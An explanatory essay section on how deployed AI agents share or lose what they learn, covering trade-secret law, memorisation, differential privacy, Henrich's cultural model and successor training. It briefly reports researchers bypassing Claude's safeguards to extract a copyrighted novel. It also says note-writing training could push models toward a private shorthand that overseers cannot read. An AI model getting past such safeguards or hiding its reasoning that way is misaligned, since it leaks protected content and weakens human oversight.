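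Trade-secret law can protect the sentence itself. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 covers secret information that has commercial value because it is secret, provided its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it so. American federal law defines trade secrets similarly. A shop that finds a reliable workaround for the payment defect might want to keep it from competitors who are still losing orders. If an AI provider spread the workaround to everyone, the shop would lose its advantage, and a court could hardly make the workaround secret again.

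Anthropic treats customer content as confidential and may use it only to carry out the contract. The confidentiality clause doesn't cover information that becomes public through no fault of Anthropic's or that Anthropic develops independently. For example, if a shop's logs reveal a defect in a software library, Anthropic can't take that knowledge from the logs, but it may use the knowledge if the library's makers publish the defect or Anthropic's own agents find it while testing the library.

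### Terms that stop customers from training rivals

Contracts also restrict customers. A customer owns what Claude writes for it, but Anthropic forbids customers to use its services to train competing AI models. Google's 2024 terms also forbid developing competing models, and OpenAI's business terms have a similar ban. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of this kind of breach.

The ban affects some channels much more than others. A company that moves from Claude to a rival's model can probably let its new agents read the old agents' notes, because reading a note doesn't train a model. The rival can't freely train its next model on those notes. It is less clear whether a company may use Claude's session logs to train its own small model to judge test failures, since people could disagree about whether such a model competes with Claude. Anthropic does allow customers to fine-tune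 a version of Claude for their own use through its fine-tuning services.

### Models that repeat their training text

These rules matter more because language models memorise some of their training text as well as learning general skills from it. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that GPT-2 could reproduce names, contact details and other text from its training data, including some passages that appeared in only one document.

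Newer models can memorise much longer texts. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues found that the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had memorised some books almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel. In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues reported similar results for commercial models. They bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards and got it to produce nearly all of that novel. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced large parts of it without a bypass, while GPT-4.1 soon refused to continue.

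A model is much less likely to reproduce a session log word for word than a famous novel, which appears on the internet many times in whole or in part. But it can leak a customer's secret without repeating the log's wording. For example, it might tell a competitor that a certain shop is losing large orders, and a search for copied text wouldn't detect the leak.

Providers also train models not to repeat private information. Anthropic does this for personal data accidentally included in Claude's training text. This reduces the risk by changing what the model writes, but it doesn't remove the information from the model's weights. Ahmed and colleagues' results for Claude show that a determined user can sometimes get around this kind of training.

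### Differential privacy

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It limits how much any one customer's data can change the probability of any result. Training is *ε*-differentially private at customer level if, for every possible result,

P(result with the customer's data) ≤ *e*^*ε* × P(result without it),

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. The number *ε* (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values are stricter. Many practical methods also allow a tiny extra probability, usually written *δ*, which the calculations below leave out.

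Suppose that a model trained without the shop's data would disclose the payment defect in a certain test with probability 0.001, by a lucky guess. If *ε* is 1, training on the shop's data can raise that to at most

2.718 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0027.

Another customer would be very unlikely to learn about the defect from the model, which is good for the shop if it wants to keep the defect secret but bad for everyone else who uses the library.

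The guarantee weakens when several customers supply the same finding, because each can multiply the probability by another 2.718. With five customers, the limit is

*e*⁵ × 0.001 ≈ 0.148.

With seven, the formula gives more than 1, so it no longer limits the probability. But these are upper limits, so they don't guarantee that a widely known finding will get through.

For example, a simple system could count how many customers' logs report the defect, add a random number and tell all instances about the defect if the total is above 6.2. The random number comes from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero and makes large values rare. With the spread set for an *ε* of 1, the chances are as follows:

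| Customers whose logs report the defect | Chance that the system shares it |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 5 | 14.8% |
| 7 | 77% |
| 10 | 99% |

The system therefore passes on findings that many customers share and blocks those that only one customer has. If a provider has thousands of customers, a common problem may easily reach the threshold of ten reports. The threshold rises quickly if the system counts many findings at once. If one customer's logs can contribute to ten different counts, each count can use only a tenth of that customer's *ε*. The random numbers must then be ten times as large, which raises the threshold to about 62 customers.

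The usual way to protect privacy in training is to limit the size of each customer's weight update and then add enough noise to hide any single update. Secure aggregation alone doesn't provide this protection.

The protection that differential privacy gives a customer also depends on what counts as one customer's data. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, trained from scratch with differential privacy. The privacy guarantee was an *ε* of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google found no sign of memorisation in its tests, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The coding agent's log of 200,000 tokens would fill about 195 such sequences. If the payment defect came up in all of them, a guarantee for each sequence would not meaningfully protect the log as a whole.

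Differential privacy also ignores what a finding is about. A bug in a public software library and a shop's secret plan to buy a competitor get the same protection if only one customer knows about each. If ten shops all had the same confidential discount from a supplier, the counting system would probably reveal it.

### Ways to share findings anyway

The most straightforward way to get customers' data for training is to ask for it. Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* describes a scheme in which organisations can volunteer their sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for model training. The choice applies to everyone in the organisation, and Anthropic keeps the data for up to two years, even if the organisation leaves earlier. Customers with zero data retention can't join.

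Retraining on full logs from customers who volunteer them can pass on skills as well as facts. But these customers probably aren't typical. Banks and hospitals have more reason to withhold their logs, and their agents may encounter problems that other customers' agents don't. A company that shares its logs also takes on a privacy risk for the benefit of all Claude users, including its competitors, so many will prefer to let others contribute.

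Anthropic's Clio, introduced in December 2024, instead looks for patterns across conversations while keeping the conversations themselves from its analysts:

1. Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out private details.
2. A program groups similar summaries.
3. Claude gives each group a title and description, again without private details.
4. The system drops groups that represent too few people or conversations.
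5. Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information, and analysts see only those that pass.

Clio relies on minimum group sizes and Claude's judgement to protect privacy, rather than a mathematical guarantee. Anthropic has used it to study what people do with Claude and to find coordinated misuse. For the coding agent, a similar system might show that many programmers are struggling with missing payments, so the provider would know where to look. Its output would be less likely to include the exact cause, and would leave it out if only one customer had found it.

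A third option is to remove the source from the finding, much as ShareMem replaces users' personal details with blanks. For example, "A shop in Leeds lost its wholesale orders because the payment library drops large requests" becomes "the payment library drops large requests". This method can share a discovery that only one customer has made, whereas differential privacy and Clio are designed to prevent such sharing.

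Removing the shop's name from the sentence, however, doesn't always make it safe to share. If only three companies use the library, the sentence may still point to one of them. If the defect itself is the secret, the sentence still reveals it. And a provider that may use content only to carry out a customer's contract doesn't gain further rights by having a model paraphrase it.

The customer can remove most of these obstacles by publishing the finding. Its agent could write a bug report with a small test that reproduces the defect on a fresh copy of the library, and an employee could check that the report contains no private data before sending it to the library's makers. Other agents could then find the report through a web search, and later models could learn it in training. This works well for the payment defect because others can reproduce it, but it would do little to pass on the agent's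 skill with test failures, since the evidence for that skill is the customer's code and months of test results.

### A laboratory's own agents

An AI laboratory that uses its own model to write its own software faces fewer of these obstacles. It owns the code and the logs, so it can put them into a shared memory store or a training run without any customer's consent. If one of its agents learns to judge test failures, the laboratory can train the next model on the full sessions, including the code that made each judgement right or wrong.

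Some restrictions remain, because the logs may contain employees' personal data or material licensed from others, and the laboratory may keep sensitive projects apart for security. But the laboratory can mostly settle these matters itself, whereas pooling customers' experience would require permission from each customer.

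## Whether limits on continual learning make AI populations culturally weak

In September 2026, Anthropic was running about 30,000 agents at once on its own work. If 30,000 people worked in one organisation and shared their results, one would expect them to build up a great deal of knowledge. There is an argument for expecting much less of the agents, and it has three premises:

1. A population's cultural strength depends on how many of its members both discover things and pass them on, not on its headcount.
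2. Deployed AI instances don't keep what they learn.
3. The remaining channels, such as notes, retraining and distillation, lose, delay or block most discoveries.

If all three are true, the number of running instances overstates how much knowledge they can build up together.

The second premise is less important than it looks. People also lose what they have learned when they die, but a culture survives this if they teach enough first. An instance can do the same by writing a good note before its session ends. Fixed weights weaken a culture mainly by limiting how long an agent can learn before it teaches, since an agent that starts afresh every day can't spend ten years becoming an expert. Most of the argument therefore depends on the third premise.

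### How many learners a culture needs

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich published a model in 2004 that makes the first premise precise. He wanted to explain why the people of Tasmania, whom rising seas had cut off from mainland Australia, seemed to have lost skills such as making bone tools. In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled member of the previous one. Most of them do worse, but a few do better through luck or insight. Average skill changes in each generation by

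−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*),

where *N* is the number of learners, *α* sets how far copies typically fall short of the original, and *β* sets how much they vary.

The formula combines two opposing effects. The best of *N* learners is ahead of the average by *β* ln *N*, so a larger population has a better teacher. But the next generation's average falls short of that teacher by *α* − 0.577*β*. Suppose *β* is 1 and *α* is 7:

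| Learners | Teacher's lead over the average | Next generation's shortfall | Change in average skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4.6 | 6.4 | −1.8 |
| 616 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 0 |
| 30,000 | 10.3 | 6.4 | +3.9 |

With these values, skill grows only if there are more than about 616 learners. If 30,000 agents work in 300 isolated groups of 100, every group is too small, but if all the agents pool what they learn, they far exceed the threshold. If they pool what they learn but only one in 50 both discovers something and passes it on, the effective population is 600, which is slightly too small.

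Anthropologists dispute the model, partly because surveys of real societies don't consistently find more complex tools in larger populations.

For AI agents, the threshold depends heavily on what they are copying. The ratio of 7 between *α* and *β* is only an example. With a ratio of 3, the threshold would be 11 learners, and with a ratio of 1, it would be two. A reader can copy the note about the payment defect almost perfectly, so a handful of agents with a shared folder could accumulate facts like that one. The skill of judging test failures is much harder to pass on through notes, so its threshold may be very high. Lowering the ratio by 1 helps as much as multiplying the number of learners by 2.7, which suggests that a company would often gain more from better notes than from more agents.

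The logarithm also means that each additional learner matters less. Going from 1,000 learners to a million adds only as much as going from one to 1,000. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, expects similar diminishing returns from AI consultants. The first thousand would learn a lot from their work and the next thousand would learn less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything very important that the others had missed.

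### Thousands of copies that think alike

Henrich's model also assumes that learners vary independently, which fits copies of one AI model poorly. If 30,000 copies start with the same mistaken idea about a problem, most will fail in the same way.

Suppose all 30,000 agents work on one problem, and the quality of their results follows a normal distribution. If the results are independent, the best should be about 4.1 standard deviations above the mean. If every pair of results has a correlation of *r*, that lead is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). With a correlation of 0.9 it falls to 1.3, the lead expected from the best of six or seven independent agents.

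| Correlation between agents' results | Independent agents with the same expected best |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 0.5 | a little over 300 |
| 0.9 | six or seven |
| 0.99 | fewer than two |

These correlations are invented, but there is good evidence that language models produce similar outputs. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each write a metaphor about time 50 times. The answers formed two main clusters, a large one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver. Across many open-ended requests, individual models repeated themselves, and models from different companies often gave very similar answers.

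Models also make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when the models came from different companies. Copies of a single model presumably have even more in common.

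None of this gives a value for the correlation in the table. Two texts can be similar in wording and still differ in the one detail that makes a program work. The correlation also matters much less when agents have different tasks, because their different experiences lead to different discoveries. One agent finds the payment defect while working on a checkout system, and another finds a fault in the database it is working on. Similarity between copies is therefore a serious handicap when thousands of them work on one hard problem, but a small one when they divide up a large amount of ordinary work.

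Continual learning could make AI systems less alike. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel counts fewer than five prominent AI minds today, all similar because they learned from roughly the same data. He expects them to diverge once each learns from its own experience. But if a developer pooled all that experience in one model, the copies would become alike again. Nisioti and colleagues' fully connected learners similarly all settled on the same mediocre invention.

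### Patel's case that experience goes to waste

The best-known argument for the second and third premises comes from a June 2025 essay by Dwarkesh Patel (2025). He imagines teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries to play, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play from scratch, and the process repeats. Patel thinks no student would ever learn this way, however good the notes became. In his 2026 predictions, he extends the example to an infinite line of students.

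His evidence from actual work is more modest. He spent perhaps over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his podcast, and rated the results five out of ten. When he wrote an essay with a model and rewrote its bad paragraphs himself, it began to make good suggestions after about four paragraphs, but it lost that understanding when the session ended. After Claude Code summarised a session, it would undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for the change. His human editors, meanwhile, kept getting better by noticing small things for themselves.

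*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that limits on continual learning are wasteful. It estimates that serving users takes 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing, and that this computing does almost nothing to improve the model. Yet a model encounters what organisations really want from it, and the mistakes it makes in practice, only when it is deployed.

Developers can't easily replace this experience with simulations. To improve a coding model, they can have a thousand agents attempt the same task in identical copies of a software project. But they can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would block them, and they can't rerun a court case or an election to find out which decision mattered. Results in such fields may also take months to arrive. The essay concludes that models will have to learn a lot from a little real experience,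 which they currently do well only within a context window.

According to the essay, some products do learn from use, including Cursor's Tab model, which predicts the edits a programmer will accept. But that model learns the same thing from all of its more than 400 million requests a day, rather than a different job for each customer.

Patel's argument is strongest for skills that depend on judgement in a particular workplace, and weaker as a general claim about notes. In several controlled tests, agents did better with notes from other agents, though often by only a few percentage points. The saxophone is also a deliberately hard case because playing it depends on the body, whereas much office work consists of facts and procedures that people write down for new colleagues.

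### Why Patel still expects AI populations to be strong

Patel doesn't conclude that AI populations will stay culturally weak. In his June 2025 essay, he predicts that once models can learn on the job, they will combine what all their copies have learned, so that one AI is in effect learning every job in the world. He thinks this might produce something like a superintelligence without any further improvement in algorithms. Another of his essays, on fully automated firms, is introduced on the Dwarkesh Podcast website with the claim that people are overlooking AIs' collective advantages.

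His December essay cites a suggestion by the researcher Beren Millidge for how this could work. Specialised agents would do jobs and bring what they learned back to a central "hive mind" model, which would distil it in batches.

He has also changed how soon he expects progress. In June 2025, he gave even odds that an AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. In December, he thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, with weaker versions before then. By June 2026, he described how learning from deployment might work at the end of 2027. An AI would work alongside someone for a week and get a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs up, the base model would distil what the AI had learned, so everyone's sessions would improve the model everyone used. The weakness would be unlikely to be permanent in that future, though his description isn't evidence that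 it is near.

The plan depends on pooling many changed copies of the weights in one model, which nobody has shown to work at this scale. Patel notes that this is different from updating one user's copy and may be harder, but he expects researchers to solve it "in due time". Averaging the copies, as Hinton describes, would nearly erase what only one of them had learned. Distilling each session separately would avoid the averaging, but the developer would still have to choose the sessions worth distilling.

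Serving separate weights is also expensive. Patel cites an estimate that a model like DeepSeek V3 uses its hardware well only when it is producing more than 2,400 texts at once from the same weights. Someone who served a personal version to just one user might pay over 100 times as much for each unit of computing. If 30,000 agents each produce one text at a time, a company could efficiently run only about 12 versions of the weights, and all the agents using a version would share whatever its weights learned.

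### Whether long contexts and notes are enough

Some researchers think AI systems can do without weight updates. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, calls continual learning a distraction. In a passage quoted by Transformer, he predicts that if developers "keep scaling systems", the result will be indistinguishable from human learning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence continual learning was an easier problem than it looked. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, but in August of that year Patel was still writing about it as something to come.

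On this view, a model with a long enough context window could simply keep its whole working life in view. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates how much experience would fit:

| Size of context window | Experience it could hold |
| --- | --- |
| 1 million tokens | About half an hour of screen recording |
| 10 million tokens | About six hours of screen recording |
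| About 35 million tokens | A year of what an office worker reads and thinks, as text |
| 10 billion tokens | About eight months of continuous screen recording |

The figure for text assumes 100,000 tokens a day, roughly equal to reading three research papers and thinking for six hours at the speed of speech. At that rate, a context window of one million tokens would hold ten days of reading and thinking.

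The longest available context windows have evidently stopped growing at anything like the rate Epoch AI reported, a factor of 30 a year, which would have made room for a year of text very soon. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old Google model, could already hold about two million tokens, and the leading models of early 2026 hold one to two million, according to Transformer. Cost is one reason. Epoch AI reports that Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that could read ten million tokens but chose not to release it because it was too expensive to run.

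*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* reports that Llama 3 70B, an older open model, needs 320 KB of memory for every token in its context. A year of text would take up about 11 TB, 80 times the size of the model. Newer designs use less memory, and a trained cache such as a Cartridge can reduce the amount further. Models also become less reliable before their context windows are full. In a test that Epoch AI describes, models running a simulated vending-machine business sometimes behaved erratically and lost large sums while they still had room in their context.

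If engineers solve all of this, each agent could use its long context to remember its own career, which would be a good answer to the second premise. But the population would not become much better at teaching, because the agents would still have to share what they learn. If 30,000 agents each take in 100,000 tokens a day, together they take in three billion, which would fill even a ten-billion-token window in just over three days. No agent can read everything the others experience, so somebody has to select and summarise, and that brings back the losses in the third premise.

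The case for notes is better, because a note can reach every instance. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz responds to the saxophone example by asking whether the task would still be impossible if the notes could run to millions of tokens, the students could build tools, and the teacher could send in the same student, in the same mental state, as often as necessary. An operator can restart an agent from the same point a thousand times with slightly different notes, whereas a person can't go back to before a mistake. Mowshowitz is confident that, with enough work and the right equipment, he could write a program for a robot that plays the saxophone almost perfectly.

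That is a good reply to the claim that notes can never be enough, but it changes the task, because the skill ends up in a program and not in the student. This works when someone can test the program automatically, as with the archives of solutions, and has a reason to make the effort. It would help less with the kind of work Patel has in mind, which involves many small judgements that differ between offices and from day to day.

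Mowshowitz is more persuasive about the lost improvement in Claude Code. He suggests writing the reason in a comment beside the code, where any agent about to change that code would see it without having to search a memory store. He admits that he doesn't know how well this works yet. He also thinks a team could resolve many of Patel's other complaints with similar tricks. For example, giving the model earlier essays with Patel's corrections would probably teach it something about his style.

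*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that developers could train models to write better notes:

1. One instance does a task and writes notes.
2. Other instances get those notes and attempt the same task, similar tasks and unrelated ones.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the notes according to how well all the attempts go, minus a small penalty for length.

The unrelated tasks matter because they teach models when to ignore a note. In Henrich's terms, this training would lower *α*, the most valuable thing a developer could change. The post only sketches the training and reports no experiment. The training could also encourage models to write in a dense private shorthand that people can't check.

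### Training the next model on what the others learned

Another reply is to compare instances with generations of people. Mathematics developed over thousands of years because each generation learned what it could and taught the next, which started from a better position. If a million instances each work for a week, they gain about 19,000 years of experience between them. A developer could train the next model on records of that work, and all its copies would start with what the earlier instances had learned.

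At 100,000 tokens a day each, those instances would produce a manageable 700 billion tokens in the week, about 5% of the 15 trillion that Meta used to train Llama 3 70B. With a new model every 60 days, a lineage would also go through about 150 generations in the 25 years of one human generation, so it could still accumulate knowledge if it lost much more in each generation than humans do.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, expects this to gradually become continual learning. In a reply to Patel, he describes how developers in the scenario fine-tune their model every week and later every day, using more and more data from real work. Cursor can already update a model faster than that, in a five-hour loop. *Prosaic Continual Learning* similarly argues that if the gap between models shrinks from 50 days to an hour, and each new model inherits its predecessor's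 notes, the process is much the same as continual learning.

nathom, in *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, objects to calling this continual learning. If Anthropic collected successful Claude Code sessions and trained its next model on them every month, nathom concedes that the models might become very powerful coding agents, but argues that they still wouldn't be learning continually. This is a fair point about individual instances, which would learn nothing lasting themselves. For the population it matters less, since a culture needs the next generation to know what the last one found out, however that happens.

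It is more important to ask where the new knowledge comes from. A model can't improve by training on everything it writes. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability it gives to a text *x*. Training on a text pushes the weights in the direction that raises log *p*(*x*), and the average push over all the texts the model might write is

Σ *p*(*x*) ∇log *p*(*x*) = ∇ Σ *p*(*x*) = ∇1 = 0.

The pushes cancel out because the probabilities always add up to 1. With a limited sample, they cancel only roughly, so the model drifts at random.

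Repeatedly training new models on output that the developer has made less varied than usual can turn a slight preference for a wrong answer into near certainty. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 60% and the right one 40%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raises the wrong answer's share to 69%. If the next model learns those proportions and the developer repeats the procedure, the share rises to 84% in the second generation and 96% in the third, without any new evidence for the wrong answer.

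Real session logs contain more than the model's own writing. The coding agent found evidence of the payment defect in program output, and the tests passed after it changed the code. Training on logs can therefore add knowledge as long as something outside the model, such as a test or a user, determines what goes into the training data. People also teach the next generation mainly from edited material, so a developer might do better to have models turn their logs into tested explanations and practice problems, then train on those.

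That requirement favours some kinds of work over others. In his reply to Patel, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that reinforcement learning could resemble the way people learn at work, by noticing when something went well and adjusting. He thinks current models are worse than people at reliably judging their own success and at learning a lot from each experience, but he regards both as differences of degree. He expects developers to compensate by using far more data and computing than any person could, since a model has to learn something only once for every copy to have it.

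So successor training is a strong answer to the argument about cultural weakness where many instances face the same problem and a test can identify good solutions. It will probably pass on better ways of judging test failures within a few releases. But a finding from one session can still get lost among the 700 billion tokens, and contracts keep most business customers' sessions out of the training data. The argument therefore still applies mainly to rare discoveries and private ones.

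### What copies inherit without schooling

A human population spends much of its time just keeping the knowledge it has. thezvi points out that an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and about four years of residency. He quotes Claude's estimate, which he finds reasonable, that people spend an hour learning for every two hours they work. An AI developer trains a model once, and every copy immediately has the resulting knowledge.

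In Henrich's model, this makes *α* zero for everything in the weights. Copies of a checkpoint can't lose knowledge as the Tasmanians may have done, however few of them are running, and even the sealed groups of 100 agents would never fall below what the model knew at release. (A lineage can still lose knowledge between models.)

A model's exceptional skill can also be copied, unlike a person's. Patel notes that human workers vary enormously in the value they add, and that the best add a disproportionate share. Copies of a model are all about equally good, so a model that matches the median worker is less useful than it might seem, because none of its copies are exceptional. But if a model matches the best people in a field, a company can have thousands of copies at that level the same day.

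These are large advantages, but they affect how much an AI population knows at the start, while the argument is about how much it adds. Thirty thousand agents with an expert's knowledge could outperform a town of amateurs for years without discovering anything. Perfect inheritance also makes the copies alike, which lowers their chance of finding something new on a shared problem. AI systems can therefore be impressive even if their populations are culturally weak, but their abilities will depend more on central training, and less on what instances work out among themselves, than one would expect from their numbers.

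### Thirty thousand agents inside one laboratory

Anthropic's internal agents are the hardest case for the argument, because customers' contracts don't stop the company from pooling what these agents learn. If the agents had one well-kept memory store, and Anthropic trained each new model on their best sessions, most of the blocking described in the third premise would disappear. Much of the delay would too, because staff can use a new model before its release. According to Patel, Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but didn't release it to the public until June, so the company's own projects could supply lessons from the model four months before the public had it.

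The number of agents doesn't measure how much they learn from each other. Many of the 30,000 might run for a few minutes, do one small job and write nothing down. Agents might also work in separate projects and be unable to read notes from other projects. Henrich's model would then treat them as, for example, 300 groups of 100 rather than one group of 30,000. To measure how much they learn from each other, one would need to know how many agents leave a note that another agent later uses, and how often the second agent improves on it.

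Agents at one laboratory also share more of their circumstances than agents at thousands of different companies. This makes a finding about the laboratory's software more useful to colleagues, but many agents will find the same thing. The agents in Hu and colleagues' study gained almost nothing from sharing once they had their own notes on the same websites. When a laboratory's agents work together on a single hard research question, they are the correlated copies described in the table, unless the laboratory deliberately gives them different starting points.

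Some discoveries also take time no matter how many agents work on them. Epoch AI quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown on how research slows down when a model takes three hours to respond instead of responding instantly. Researchers can run many experiments at once, but they need the results of one round before they can choose the next. If each round takes three weeks, there can be at most about 17 in a year. More agents can run more experiments in each round and choose them better, but they still have to wait for the results.

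Within those limits, a laboratory's agents could plausibly build up knowledge of software engineering and AI research much faster than deployed instances do. Work in both fields is easy to record as text, and programs can check many of the results. The laboratory's agents would learn far less about how a hospital schedules operations or why a particular shop's customers return their orders. Customers' agents deal with such things every day, but what they learn mostly stays with the customer or is lost when the session ends.
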